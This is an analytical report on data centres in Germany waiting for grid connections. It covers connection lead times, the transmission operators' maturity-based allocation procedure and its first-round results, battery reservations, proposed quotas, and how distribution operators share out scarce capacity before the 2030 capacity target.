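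The bottleneck may also be much further away, in the transmission grid that feeds the 110,000-volt grid. A DSO with a free bay may then have to wait for a TSO to add a transformer or a line. BDEW argues that grids need to be planned well ahead of demand because data centres use a lot of power and cluster near internet exchange points. VDE reports that near Frankfurt, the DSO Syna and the TSO Amprion had to withdraw signed connection contracts because they could provide the promised power only much later. Developers therefore cannot fully rely on a signed contract if it depends on grid expansion that another company has yet to finish.

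Equipment takes years to arrive. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in early 2025 that buyers worldwide waited up to four years for a large power transformer and two to three years for cables, almost twice as long as in 2021. Operators can shorten the wait by ordering standard models before they know which project will use them, and some developers order their own transformers before they have all their permits. In both cases, the buyer risks being left with expensive equipment and no project to use it.

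New lines need their own permits. An overhead line at 110,000 volts or more normally goes through a formal planning procedure in which authorities examine the route and its environmental effects, and residents can object and later sue. This procedure can easily take longer than building the line. A short underground cable to a nearby substation is usually simpler to approve, which is one reason developers pay high prices for plots next to substations.

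The data centre's own permits affect the timetable less. A building permit takes up to about six months, and the emissions permit required for large backup generators takes around seven months if the documents are complete, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The German Datacenter Association (GDA), which represents operators and suppliers, says generator permits often take more than a year. The law firm's figure is probably optimistic, because incomplete documents and disputes over chimney heights are common, though the GDA's members presumably remember the difficult cases best. Either way, the developer can obtain these permits while the grid operator works on the connection.

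All of this work needs electricians, engineers and planners, and data centre builders compete with the grid operators for them. In its strategy, the federal government cites a labour market forecast that the number of key occupations with shortages, including in construction and production, will double by 2029. More money for the grid will therefore not speed up construction proportionally.

### How long are the waits?

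The IEA estimated that data centres in Germany wait up to seven years for a grid connection, while the Cologne energy supplier RheinEnergie put the wait at 10 to 15 years. Clean Energy Wire's *Data centres in Germany planning own fossil fuel plants* (July 2025) cites both estimates from the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background.

The IEA's figure is the upper end of a national estimate, so many projects should be faster. RheinEnergie, a regional supplier, gives a range whose shortest wait is longer than the IEA's longest. Conditions in the Rhineland may explain much of the difference. In September 2026 Jendrischik reported that businesses in the Rhenish lignite-mining area were waiting up to 15 years. Six months earlier, the government had named the same area in its strategy as an example of a favourable location for the grid. The area has strong transmission lines, built for its power stations,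 but these evidently do not guarantee a quick connection to the local grid.

Neither estimate comes with a definition of when the wait begins and ends. Counting from the first enquiry instead of from an accepted offer adds about a year. A site that receives 20 MW after three years and the other 80 MW after nine could be counted as a three-year wait or a nine-year one. The step-by-step estimates above suggest that up to seven years is realistic for a site where an existing substation has room, and 10 years or more for one that has to wait for a new line, so neither figure should be read as a German average.

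The lobby paper *Herausforderung Netzanschluss* warned in December 2025 that many places would be unable to connect any new data centres, industrial areas or gas power stations for ten years. This figure is even less suitable as a forecast than the previous two, because it assumed the rules at the time would stay in place, and under those rules battery projects threatened to take all the free switch bays. The government changed the power plant regulation at the end of 2025 to prevent this, and the transmission system operators changed their procedure a few months later.

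### When does a project need its promise to count by 2030?

A data centre takes two to three years to build, plus about half a year for the building permit. Most of this time comes after the developer has a firm promise of power, because banks and large tenants rarely commit before then. The grid connection takes at least three years from the accepted offer, one for design and two for construction. In most projects it therefore takes longer than the data centre and determines how late the promise can come. The table shows the latest date for the promise if everything goes to plan and the data centre takes two years to build.

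| Situation at the site | Time from promise to operation | Latest promise for the end of 2030 | Latest promise for autumn 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection already built | 2.5 years | mid-2028 | spring 2027 |
| Room at a substation, fast construction | 3 years | end of 2027 | autumn 2026 |
| Room at a substation, slow construction | 5 years | end of 2025 | autumn 2024 |
| New substation or line needed | at least 6 years | end of 2024 | autumn 2023 |

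To be connected by the end of 2030, a new site realistically needs a promise of a grid connection by about the end of 2027, and the grid operator must then be able to finish the connection within three years. The developer would have to enter the procedure by early 2027, because the study, the offer and its acceptance take eleven months. New sites with neither a promised connection nor one in place are already too late to meet the digital minister's earlier deadline of autumn 2029.

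The timing is even tighter if the published waiting times run from the application. A developer facing a seven-year wait would have had to apply by the end of 2023 to have power by the end of 2030. With a wait of 10 to 15 years, the developer would have had to apply between the end of 2015 and the end of 2020, before the current AI boom. The capacity that counts in 2030 will therefore come mostly from projects already promised a grid connection, extensions of existing sites and a small number of new projects in places with spare grid capacity. Some projects may also start with part of their power under a flexible connection agreement.

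The government will first check the capacity figures in early 2029, after every date in the table. The number and size of accepted connection offers at the end of 2027 would be a much earlier indicator, and the grid operators already have this information.

### Why do reserved connections lie unused?

Some of the capacity that grid operators have promised is not supplying anyone. Reserving a connection costs little compared with what it may be worth, because a plot with a secure connection can sell for far more than one without. According to the strategy, infrastructure funds and private equity investors are securing land and energy capacity early for possible data centres. Some of them will build, while others hope to sell to someone who will. In 2025 the ÜNB reported worrying "secondary markets" for grid connections but did not say how much capacity was changing hands.

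Many requests for a grid connection never become projects. Clean Energy Wire reported in July 2025 that the local grid operator in Brandenburg, the state around Berlin, had received 170 enquiries from data centres since 2022 with a total capacity of 22 GW, more than seven times the IT connection load of all German data centres. It had connected only two, with a capacity of 100 MW. The enquiries are a poor measure of real demand, since developers often ask about several plots for the same project and an enquiry commits them to nothing. But some serious plans are also dropped. Google gave up a long-planned data centre in the Brandenburg town of Mittenwalde, citing problems with the grid connection.

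Serious developers also ask for more capacity than they expect to use. They plan above the average need to cover cooling on the hottest days, as VDE confirms, and they know that a later increase could mean joining the queue again. A 10 million euro contribution is small on a billion-euro project, so ordering an extra 20 MW is a sensible precaution for the developer. But the grid operator has to keep those 20 MW free for a load that may never come.

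Even a data centre of the right size takes years to fill, because a colocation operator opens its halls one after another and tenants install their servers gradually. Once the site is fully let, 80 MW of computing equipment at the 2025 average utilisation of 57 percent draws about 46 MW, or around 55 MW with overhead. If tenants have taken only a third of the space after the first year, the site draws less than 20 MW on average out of the 100 MW reserved. The operator cannot simply give the rest to someone else, because it has a contract to deliver all 100 MW as soon as the tenants need them. AI data centres with a single user may fill faster.

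The growth curve that applicants submit to the TSOs shows in which years part of their reserved capacity will be free. An operator could lend that part to another customer for a limited time, or promise each applicant only what it needs in a given year. Either arrangement would be difficult to enforce. The government wants developers who miss their project milestones to lose their reservations. The TSOs agree that mature projects should come first, but they consider close monitoring of each customer's progress too much work and prefer early payments as a test of seriousness. At 1,000 euros per megawatt, the first payment is too low to deter an investor who expects to resell the site for millions. Payments alone will probably not free much capacity unless later instalments are much higher and fall due before construction starts.

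## How are scarce connections to the transmission grid shared out?

Developers of large batteries took most advantage of cheap reservations. At the end of 2022, the four TSOs had requests for 15 GW of connection capacity from storage projects and large consumers. Three years later they had requests for 220 GW, according to slides Jahns (2026) presented for the TSO 50Hertz. As long as the TSOs processed requests in order of arrival, a data centre or factory that applied late had to wait behind all earlier requests.

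### The battery queue

Operators charge large batteries when electricity is cheap, for instance around noon in summer, and sell the power when it is expensive. Germany needs many batteries to balance wind and solar power, but far fewer than developers have applied for. In the grid development plan, the TSOs expect 41 to 94 GW of batteries in 2037, depending on the scenario. By the end of 2025, they had reserved 54 GW for batteries and had requests for 177 GW.

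Other counts of the queue are similar. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's grid operators grant 23 GW in new connections* (2026) reports that requests led by battery developers came to 226 GW at the start of 2025, and that many of the projects were speculative. Modo Energy's *How to apply for transmission grid connection under Germany's new Reifegradverfahren* (2026) gives 211 GW for September 2025. The counts probably differ in what they include, so the lower figure does not show that the queue was getting shorter. Modo Energy also says the reservations had filled nearly all the remaining capacity until the end of the decade. A substation could therefore be fully reserved before anyone had built a battery there.

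KraftNAV, the regulation for connecting power plants, made the problem worse. It applies to plants of 100 MW or more and requires grid operators to process requests in order of arrival, with fixed deadlines. Batteries both draw electricity from the grid and feed it in. In June 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur took the provisional view that KraftNAV applied to them in principle, but only to the feed-in side.

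In December 2025 the government took large batteries out of KraftNAV, which put them under the same section of the Energy Industry Act as data centres. That section leaves the TSOs wide discretion, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany maturity evaluation procedure for transmission grid connections* (2026), so they could design one procedure for both groups. TenneT had asked for a joint procedure that autumn and suggested starting with batteries if a solution for everyone took too long. Power plants of 100 MW or more, including the new gas plants the government wants, stay under KraftNAV.

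Batteries kept their existing reservations after the change. Binding promises remain valid, according to the TSOs' questions and answers for applicants, Vier ÜNB's *Reifegradverfahren für Netzanschlüsse an das Übertragungsnetz* (2026). Promises to batteries had reached 66.4 GW when the new procedure began in April 2026. If this figure is comparable with the 54 GW from the end of 2025, the TSOs promised batteries another 12 GW in the last three months of the old system.

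### From application to offer

The TSOs published a draft of the maturity procedure on 5 February 2026 and the binding rules on 1 April, when the first round opened. The procedure covers batteries, data centres, factories and electrolysers (plants that make hydrogen with electricity) that want to connect to the transmission grid. If a customer of 100 MW or more forces a DSO to request a stronger link to the transmission grid, and the link requires construction, the TSOs rank that request alongside the others. A data centre that connects to a DSO's grid at 110,000 volts can therefore depend on the TSOs' ranking without applying to a TSO.

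Developers had until 30 June to apply. Each application covers one connection point, but a developer can apply for several if it pays the 50,000 euro fee and supplies complete documents for each one. A developer may ask for more power than the substation has, in which case the transmission system operator (TSO) can offer a smaller connection. The TSOs do not check in advance whether an application is complete. They may, but need not, ask an applicant to clarify a small mistake. An applicant that fails the minimum requirements is excluded from the round and gets half the fee back.

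The TSOs then had five months to check the applications, score them, assign capacity and run the grid calculations. They use the scores only where applications compete for the same capacity. The sole applicant at a substation has only to meet the minimum requirements.

Applicants accept an offer by paying a deposit of 1,500 euros per megawatt, 50% more than the TSOs proposed in 2025. For a 100 MW project, the deposit and application fee total 200,000 euros. The TSOs accept only cash, not a bank guarantee, and later deduct the deposit from the construction cost contribution. They keep it if the project fails for reasons that count as the developer's risk, including missing permits and changes in political conditions. Developers who receive an offer because another applicant declined get their own month to decide. The first round should end by February 2027, according to *Final framework for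 Grid Connection "Maturity Model" published* (2026), an analysis of the rules by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz.

A reservation applies only to the project and technology in the application, so a developer cannot win a connection for a battery and then build a data centre. The TSO can also revoke the reservation if the developer changes the project so much that it would not have won. Both rules make it harder to trade in connections, although an investor can presumably still sell the whole project company with its reservation.

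### What earns points

The TSOs score applications on four criteria. Jahns lists the minimum requirements and the evidence that earns extra points.

| Criterion | Weight | Minimum | Extra points for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 30% | Exclusive agreement with the landowner, land register extract, permit strategy | Ownership or a firm contract, contact with the permit authorities |
| Technical concept | 30% | Site plan, technical forms, plan for the cable route | Design of the main electrical equipment, detailed study of the route |
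| Applicant's capability | 30% | Company details, procurement list | Quotes or orders for equipment with long delivery times, credit report or early payment of the deposit |
| Benefit to the grid | 10% | None | Several applicants or technologies sharing one connection |

The first three criteria make up 90 percent of the possible score, and grid benefit makes up the other 10 percent. A project with full marks for grid benefit but half marks on the other three reaches only 55 percent. Gleiss Lutz's *Minimum requirements & maturity-level prioritisation* (2026) shows that the February draft gave all four criteria equal weight and let a developer earn up to three points by combining technologies on one site. The draft also required extensive proof of project financing. Applicants criticised this as favouring large companies, and the TSOs dropped the requirement.

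Money still helps, because a developer who can buy land before securing a grid connection scores higher than one with only an exclusive agreement for the land. If a site is made up of several plots, the TSOs score it by the plot with the weakest contract. Distance to the substation does not affect the score.

Ties are likely because the scale has only 11 points. The TSOs first prefer the older application, but only applicants who filed complete documents before 5 February 2026 keep their original date. If applications are still tied, the TSOs prefer projects that need more power at an existing site, which mainly helps factories. If that doesn't break the tie, they draw lots.

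None of the criteria concerns what the electricity is for. An AI data centre, a steelworks and a battery with equally good paperwork get the same score, apart from the small share of it that depends on grid benefit. Favouring one type of customer could conflict with the TSOs' duty of equal treatment. It is disputed whether the law supports even the current ranking. According to Jahns's presentation, the change to KraftNAV made a legally secure procedure possible, but Gleiss Lutz considers the procedure's legal basis unclear. No court seems to have ruled on it yet, but the first round left 292 applications without an offer, so a lawsuit would not be surprising.

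### The first round

On 1 December 2026 the TSOs announced 54 offers totalling 23 GW. They had received 346 applications for 156 GW, so about 15 percent succeeded, by both number and capacity. Batteries received 35 offers for 12.4 GW and data centres 12 offers for 5.6 GW. The remaining seven, for about 5 GW, went to other large consumers.

In October, Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to secure transmission grid connections for data centres and industry* (2026) had put the same 346 applications at 147 GW. The lower figure comes from statistics that the TSOs published while they were still examining the applications. They may have corrected some entries since, or counted projects differently where a battery's feed-in and consumption differed, but neither explanation is confirmed. The 9 GW difference hardly affects the success rate by capacity, which is 15 or 16 percent.

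The table adds the new offers to the promises the TSOs had made before April 2026, using the totals in Clean Energy Wire's December report.

| Connection capacity in GW | Promised before April 2026 | Offered in the first round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 66.4 | 12.4 | 78.8 |
| Data centres | 4.5 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Electrolysers and other industry | 6.2 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| All | 77.1 | 23.0 | 100.1 |

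Data centres received 24 percent of the capacity in the first round of the new procedure, more than they had accumulated in all the years before. They had 6 percent of the capacity promised under the old system.

Batteries still received more than half of the capacity, probably because so many applied. In 50Hertz's area, 141 of the 179 applications (79 percent) were for batteries, and other TSOs reported similarly high shares. If the share was also 79 percent nationwide, about 13 percent of battery applications succeeded, compared with about 26 percent of all others. The ranking therefore does not seem to favour batteries, even though a battery is quicker to plan than a factory.

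The 12 data centre offers average 467 MW. If cooling and other overhead add a quarter to the computing load, each site could supply about 370 MW of computing equipment, an eighth of all German capacity in 2025. A few developers may hold most of the offers. Orrön Energy (2026), a Swedish renewable energy company, announced on the same day as the TSOs that it had received offers for 2.1 GW of data centres and 1.8 GW of batteries in Germany. If all 2.1 GW comes from the first round, as the date suggests, the company has more than a third of the new data centre capacity. It would probably need partners or buyers to build on that scale.

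### Are the promises enough for the 2030 target?

On paper, transmission system operators have promised or offered data centres more than enough grid connection capacity to double Germany's IT connection load. Doubling it takes 3.6 to 3.9 GW of new capacity, a little under 40 percent of the 10.1 GW promised or offered.

Before the first round, each transmission system operator published its available connection points and the earliest year projects could start. Gleiss Lutz summarised this information in April.

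| TSO | Area | Connection points | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50Hertz | Eastern Germany and Hamburg | 11 | 2029 |
| TenneT Germany | From Schleswig-Holstein to Bavaria | 10 | 2030 |
| Amprion | Much of the west, including the Rhineland | 10 | 2032 |
| TransnetBW | Baden-Württemberg | 9 | 2032 |

Any first-round offer from Amprion or TransnetBW comes too late for the target. If the 5.6 GW for data centres were spread in proportion to the connection points, about 2.9 GW would be in the areas of 50Hertz and TenneT, where connections could start by the end of 2030. Orrön Energy's connections are to be available from 2030 (Dobler, 2026, *Orrön Energy erhält Netzanschlussangebote für 4 Gigawatt Rechenzentren und Batteriespeicher in Deutschland*). These are the earliest dates, and a connection that starts in late 2030 leaves no time for delays. If the deadline is autumn 2029, as the digital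 minister has implied, almost no first-round connections will count towards the target.

The 4.5 GW of older connection promises matter more for 2030 because they took up most of the grid capacity available this decade. On their own, they exceed the requirement by only 15 to 25 percent. Some may also have later connection dates, or belong to sites that were already running in 2025 and so are part of the baseline.

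New data centres in the east and north can use the earlier dates, but the largest cluster is around Frankfurt, where Amprion is one of the TSOs. For a developer who wants to be close to the internet exchange there, a connection in Brandenburg is not a substitute. Operators that train AI models have more choice of location, because training does not require a fast connection to users. The early connections are therefore more useful for meeting the AI target than for expanding the ordinary cloud services that make up most of the gap between the overall target and Borderstep's forecast.

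Some projects will fail. The deposit for an average data centre in the first round is only 700,000 euros, so accepting an offer is weak evidence that the developer will build. Developers have until early January 2027 to decide, and the 5.6 GW could shrink then. The older promises are no safer, because their holders did not have to secure land or a permit strategy to the standard the TSOs now require, though some have had years to make progress.

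The two totals probably have little formal overlap, because a developer whose old reservation remains valid has no reason to apply again for the same capacity. But several developers may be counting on the same few cloud companies as tenants, and one developer may have applied at two substations for a single project.

Gradual expansion also reduces the capacity that will count towards the 2030 target. Only halls that have been built count, though they count in full even if they are half-empty. A developer with a 467 MW connection will normally build in stages, and a site that opens in 2030 might have 50 or 100 MW of computing capacity by the end of that year.

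The following scenarios combine these effects. The percentages are assumptions, and overhead again adds a quarter to the computing load.

| Scenario for the end of 2030 | Older promises in use | First-round offers in use | Grid connection capacity | IT connection load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 20% | 4.7 GW | 3,800 MW |
| Middle | 60% | 10% | 3.3 GW | 2,600 MW |
| Low | 40% | 0% | 1.8 GW | 1,400 MW |

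The target requires an additional 2,980 MW of IT connection load, which only the high scenario reaches with transmission connections alone. However, Borderstep expects small edge data centres, which connect to local grids, to grow by 770 MW, and operators can also extend existing sites that have spare capacity. These additions would be enough to meet the target in the middle scenario but not in the low one. Whether Germany meets the target depends mainly on how much of the older 4.5 GW gets built.

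The promised grid connections look more likely to be enough after 2030. Bitkom's outlook for 2035 implies about 6,600 MW more computing capacity than in 2025, which would need roughly 8.3 GW of grid connection capacity. Developers could get all of that from the transmission grid by using four fifths of the promised 10.1 GW, or less if local grids supply some of it.

Later rounds are unlikely to add much toward the 2030 target. Gleiss Lutz concludes from the published connection points that the first round included nearly all the capacity expected over roughly ten years. That leaves newly built capacity and whatever failed projects release for later rounds. The TSOs have not set a date for the second round and want to consider their experience and any new laws first. Unsuccessful applicants can enter again without another fee, but they must resubmit everything for the same connection point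 and meet the rules then in force. If the second round opened in April 2027 and followed the first round's timetable, offers would arrive at the end of November 2027, only weeks before the latest date a typical new site can receive a connection promise and still open by 2030.

### The dispute over quotas

The TSOs no longer want to choose between customers purely on how mature their projects are. In 2025 TenneT asked for a legal basis to secure or prioritise connections for industry and power plants. In October 2026 all four TSOs called for clear political guidelines, and TenneT Germany's chief executive, Tim Meyerjürgens, argued that how scarce capacity is allocated determines investment and jobs. 50Hertz warned in November that the battery boom could block connections for new industrial companies for years, according to the news report *Batterie-Boom* (2026). When announcing the first round's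 results, the TSOs said they "urgently" needed quotas for certain types of installation, to leave room for industrial decarbonisation, new or growing companies and digital competitiveness.

The economics ministry is planning something similar. In October, ministry sources told the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background that the ministry wanted to secure access to the transmission grid by law for data centres and industry, Clean Energy Wire reported. It is not yet clear how much capacity the ministry would set aside, or whether data centres and factories would have separate shares. An earlier draft of the connection law, dated April 2026 and discussed in BDEW's *EnWG- und EEG-Regelungen zum Netzanschlussverfahren* (2026), would instead have had the TSOs propose an allocation procedure to the Bundesnetzagentur by 1 January 2027 and allowed them to set priorities themselves. The TSOs would rather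 have politicians choose between batteries, factories and data centres, which is understandable, since the losers could otherwise accuse a grid company of making industrial policy.

Storage companies argue that the electricity system needs their batteries. Their association, BVES, made that point about the maturity procedure in its *Positionspapier zur Verfahrensbeschreibung der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber für ein Reifegradverfahren* (2026), months before the ministry's plan became known. Data centres also benefit from batteries, because they draw power on windless evenings when electricity is scarce. Under a quota, a battery ready for construction could lose its place to a data centre with no tenants.

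These are good reasons to build batteries, but not to leave all the remaining connections open to them. Batteries have already been promised 78.8 GW of connections, almost twice the lowest figure in the TSOs' scenarios for 2037 and not far below the highest. Many of these batteries will never be built. Amprion signed its first connection agreement for a large battery only in October 2026, for a 350 MW project in Lower Saxony, according to Enerdata's *GIGA Storage obtains grid permission for a 350 MW/1.4 GWh BESS* (2026). But even if half of the promised capacity were never built, the rest would roughly match the lowest scenario.

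Factories that want to replace gas with electricity have the strongest case for protection. A chemical plant or steelworks cannot move to a substation with free capacity, whereas most battery developers and many data centre developers can choose their site. Factories also often wait to decide on such investments until they know the electricity price and available subsidies, so they may have less progress to show when applications close. But industry has reason to be wary of sharing a quota with data centres. A dozen data centres received more capacity in the first round than all the factories and electrolysers together, and a few more projects of that size could use up a shared quota.

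A quota set in megawatts might not reserve what is scarce, because the transmission grid is often shorter of free switch bays than of power. The government would also have to decide what happens to capacity that the preferred group does not claim. If the TSOs had to hold it back indefinitely, the quota would block connections, which it is meant to prevent. The European right of access to the grid also limits such a quota.

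A quota on new connections would come too late to have much effect on the 2030 target, because the first round has already allocated most of the next decade's capacity. A rule cancelling failed projects' reservations could do more. If a fifth of the capacity promised to batteries lapsed, almost 16 GW would become available, four times what the target requires, and some of it would have connection dates before 2030. The TSOs would have to cancel those reservations by about the end of 2027 for data centres to use the capacity in time.

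## Where are the local grids full, and who gets the remaining capacity?

Most data centres draw their power from a distribution system operator (DSO), so spare capacity at a transmission substation helps them only if the regional grid below it also has room, which it often doesn't. Maier (2026) reports in *Verteilnetzpaket* that the energy association BDEW and the municipal utilities association VKU wrote to the economics minister about this on 20 November 2026. They warned that more and more operators lacked capacity for large connections, although DSOs had doubled their investment within three years.

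### Frankfurt, Berlin and the Rhineland

The Frankfurt area has over 1,100 MW of IT connection load, and the projects announced in Hesse would need roughly 2,250 MW of grid connection capacity, with a quarter added for overhead. The cluster is still growing quickly despite the shortage. Bitkom cites a forecast from the property company CBRE that operators there would add 187 MW in 2025, more than in London, Amsterdam or Paris. These data centres use connections that grid operators promised years ago, so the growth doesn't show what a new applicant can get. In the transmission system operators' (TSOs') first round, Amprion's earliest date for a new connection was 2032. Developers are therefore moving into Rhineland-Palatinate and Bavaria, for example to Nierstein, less than 40 kilometres from Frankfurt.

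Berlin and Brandenburg are becoming the second large cluster. Berlin ranks fifth among the 16 federal states by data centre capacity and Brandenburg eleventh, but the local grid operator in Brandenburg alone had received enquiries for 22 GW by mid-2025. Only 1.7 percent of the space in Berlin's existing data centres was vacant that year. New connections to 50Hertz's grid can start in 2029, but that date may slip because delays at 50Hertz's substations are already holding up customers in Hamburg.

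In the Rhenish lignite area, new businesses are waiting 10 to 15 years for a grid connection. The municipality of Rommerskirchen is developing a business park for data centres, industry and logistics beside the Neurath power station. According to Jendrischik, its mayor has had to put off a data centre operator, a haulier with electric lorries and a robotics company that might have created 500 to 1,000 jobs. The park can get no more than one megawatt until the early 2030s, for construction work. Nearby Frechen could not even get a connection for a care home. Microsoft, which is building data centres in the area, expects to wait even longer for its further plans, with its Germany chief, Agnes Heftberger, speaking of "2040 plus x".

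Only the transmission lines in this area fit the government strategy's description of it as favourable for the grid. Hauliers and medium-sized data centres need the local grid, which is where the mayor of Bedburg, Sascha Solbach, says the shortage is. Only customers large enough to connect directly to the transmission grid benefit from its lines, and Amprion's date of 2032 applies to them too. The description is therefore misleading for anyone who wants to open a site by 2030.

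Westnetz, the area's distribution system operator, plans work at about 250 substations and on more than 10,000 kilometres of lines by 2028. Its regional head, Michael Stangel, estimated that the whole expansion, including 35 substations and new line routes, would cost 20 billion euros and take 10 to 15 years. Delivery of a new transformer now takes three to five years, up from three to six months. Keeping the area's last lignite units in reserve after March 2030 would not help, because it would add no transformers or cables to the local grid.

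Grid capacity is also short outside the best-known locations. Since 2 November 2026, Hamburg's distribution grid operator has granted no additional connections above 1.5 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is roughly 1.5 MW for a data centre. It will still build more than 400 MW of connections already under contract, equal to more than a fifth of the grid's peak load of about 1,800 MW. In Mittelbaden, on the upper Rhine, a bottleneck in the 110,000-volt grid affects about 80 percent of the local operator's area.

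| Area | Earliest date for large new connections | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Rhine-Main | 2032 in Amprion's grid | Transmission and regional grids |
| Berlin and Brandenburg | 2029 in 50Hertz's grid | Substations |
| Rhenish lignite area | Early 2030s in Rommerskirchen, full expansion between 2036 and 2041 | Local substations and lines |
| Hamburg | No date, the DSO reviews its capacity yearly | Links to 50Hertz's grid |
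| Mittelbaden | First relief in 2030 (Offenburg) and 2032 (Lahr), full expansion 2035 to 2037 | 110,000-volt grid |

Most of these dates fall after 2030. A data centre that depends on them can open by 2030 only if it already has a promise of grid capacity or takes over capacity that someone else gives up.

### How do DSOs share out what is left?

Germany has more than 800 DSOs, and the law does not tell them how to allocate grid capacity. Netze BW, the largest in Baden-Württemberg, long served applicants in order of arrival. In July 2026 it warned developers of a "day X" when additional demand would exceed what its grids could connect (slides from Netze BW's *Projektiererveranstaltung*, 2026). A month later it switched to a points system for large consumers (*Netze BW führt Reifegradverfahren für Netzanschluss von Anlagen ab 950 Kilowatt*, 2026).

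The regional energy association VfEW drew up the rules in *Netzanschluss* (2026), which recommends one allocation round a year for customers above 950 kW, a threshold that covers practically every commercial data centre. Hospitals, schools, housing, the armed forces and other essential services are exempt whatever their size, and the DSO still serves them first come, first served. All other customers submit a complete application, score themselves and upload the evidence. The DSO then allocates capacity in order of score until it runs out. It tells unsuccessful applicants how many points they would have needed, and they must reapply for the next round.

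The maximum is 100 points, and VfEW's *Vergabe von Netzanschlusskapazitäten* (2026) specifies how to earn them.

| Criterion | Maximum | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 16 | 13 for a reservation or purchase option, 16 for ownership or a lease of at least ten years |
| Permits | 19 | 7 for documented contact with the authorities, 19 for the main permits |
| Customer's own substation | 15 | 4 for a circuit diagram, 11 for suppliers' quotes, 15 for firm orders |
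| Tie to the location | 34 | All or nothing |
| Waiting time | 16 | 1 for each half-year since a complete request, including one just begun |

An applicant can earn the 34 points for location either by expanding an existing site or by supplying waste heat to a local heating network, mainly for homes and other essential customers. The first option favours factories and data centres that already operate on the site. For the second, a preliminary contract is enough if it comes with a technical plan. A new data centre with such a contract earns almost as many points as it would for owning the land and holding all the main permits, which together bring 35.

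Other operators divide the capacity instead of ranking the applicants. Once a year, Hamburg's DSO will calculate how much capacity has become available and split it between new applicants and existing customers. Hospitals and local public transport have priority, and energy-intensive installations will get no additional capacity in the first round. The operator says Frankfurt, Berlin and Düsseldorf already use similar procedures. The Bundesnetzagentur has consulted on a version in which every applicant gets an equal share. Netze BW welcomed the proposal but has since chosen a points system.

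Suppose that a substation has 30 MW free and three applicants want 60 MW between them:

- A new data centre wants 30 MW. It has a purchase option on the land (13 points), has spoken to the authorities (7), holds suppliers' quotes (11) and has waited three years (6). It has 37 points.
- A factory wants 10 MW more at its existing site (34). It owns the land (16), has spoken to the authorities (7), has a circuit diagram (4) and has waited one year (2). It has 63 points.
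- A battery project wants 20 MW. It has a long lease (16), all its permits (19) and firm orders (15), and has waited two years (4). It has 54 points.

The table compares the points system with order of arrival and two ways of dividing the capacity. With equal shares, each applicant gets a third of the capacity. With proportional division, each gets the same percentage of its request, which is half in this case.

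| Applicant | Request | Order of arrival | Points | Equal shares | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre | 30 MW | 30 MW | 0 MW | 10 MW | 15 MW |
| Factory | 10 MW | 0 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW | 5 MW |
| Battery | 20 MW | 0 MW | 20 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |

After eight years of waiting, the data centre would have the full 16 points for waiting time but only 47 in total, too few to win. A heat contract would immediately raise its score from 37 to 71 points. It would then rank first and receive all 30 MW, and the factory and the battery would get none.

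Dividing the capacity avoids such jumps, but applicants can use other tactics to get more. Under proportional division, the data centre could ask for 60 MW instead of 30 and receive 20 MW instead of 15. With equal shares, it could apply through three companies and get 18 MW instead of 10. An operator that divides capacity therefore needs to check who owns the applicants and how much power they really need.

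Partial connections also suit some customers better than others. A data centre can open one hall with 10 MW and add the rest later, although its lenders may not accept an open-ended wait. A factory that wants to replace a gas furnace with an electric one may have no use for half the power it needs. The points system is better for such a factory, and reasonably good for the 2030 target, because extensions of existing data centres can be ready sooner than new sites. However, a developer with several plots will find it hard to compare its chances, because each DSO sets its own rules. Bayernwerk Netz in Bavaria, for example, sorts applicants by type of installation and has separate provisions for temporary connections.

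### What does the survey of congested areas measure?

In September 2026 the consultancy E-Bridge published figures on Germany's existing congested grid areas, which it had collected for the economics ministry (*Zahlen zu bestehenden Netzengpassgebieten veröffentlicht*, 2026). Agora Energiewende (2026) defines congested areas as those with a notable need for redispatch, which means that grid operators order power plants, often wind and solar farms, to change their output because the lines are full. The debate about the ministry's reform uses the term in this sense, rather than for places where a data centre cannot connect.

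The ministry wanted such a definition for its "redispatch clause", which would give new wind and solar plants in congested areas worse connection terms. The July draft set the threshold at 5 percent of annual generation. An earlier draft set it at 3 percent, and 90 rural districts would have qualified based on 2025 figures. Agora Energiewende warned that designating too many areas could severely slow the expansion of renewable power.

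An area with too much wind power can be a good location for a data centre. If a substation sends up to 300 MW of wind power into the transmission grid, a 50 MW data centre on the local side would use some of the surplus on windy days. On calm days, the same transformer could usually carry 50 MW in the other direction, but whether it can do so reliably depends on the other customers and on what happens if a transformer fails. A shortage of grid capacity for new consumption, as in the Rhineland, is a different problem that a survey of redispatch does not identify. Both problems can occur in the same region.

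### What would the grid package change for consumers?

The grid package would give operators a clearer legal basis for choosing between applicants. They could rank requests by criteria set in law instead of by arrival, and the TSOs would have to run a connection procedure suited to batteries and data centres. Developers would keep a reservation only while their project progressed, and operators would have to publish where their grids have spare capacity. Where congestion is foreseeable, an operator could under certain conditions require a flexible connection agreement, which limits the power a customer can draw at certain times. According to BDEW, the draft of 17 July also gave operators the right to reduce customers' grid capacity. This presumably applies to capacity that customers have reserved but do not use.

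Progress checks and published capacity would probably help data centres most. A developer who can see free capacity before buying land has less reason to send enquiries to five operators. Cancelling stalled reservations would also free up grid capacity without construction. The government expects the Bundesnetzagentur to need only about 25 additional posts for supervision, at a cost of 3.6 million euros a year, according to the August version of the bill published by the Bundestag.

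Parliament had not passed the package by early December 2026. The cabinet adopted it on 29 July, and the Bundestag held the first reading in late September. Experts sharply criticised the redispatch clause at a committee hearing on 7 October (Jeglinski, *Experten üben heftige Kritik am Redispatch-Vorbehalt*, 2026). The coalition parties had planned to pass the bill the following week but could not agree (Wiedemann, *Energienovellen*, 2026). They reached a deal on 30 November as part of a larger energy package, but did not name a date for the vote (taz, *Einigung bei Energiegesetzen*, 2026). The economics ministry tried until the last moment to talk the conservative members of parliament out of the changes, but failed. On 3 December, Wiedemann listed bioenergy and a cap on land leases, neither of which concerns data centres, among the points still open.

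For developers, the most important criticism is that the package reorders the queue but sets no deadline for a connection. Jendrischik (2026), in *Netzbetreiber wie Westnetz haben keinen Grund zur Eile*, argues that grid operators gain nothing from working faster and that the package will do little to change this. The environmental organisation WWF (2026) agreed with the ministry about the problem but found hardly any adequate measures in the July draft.

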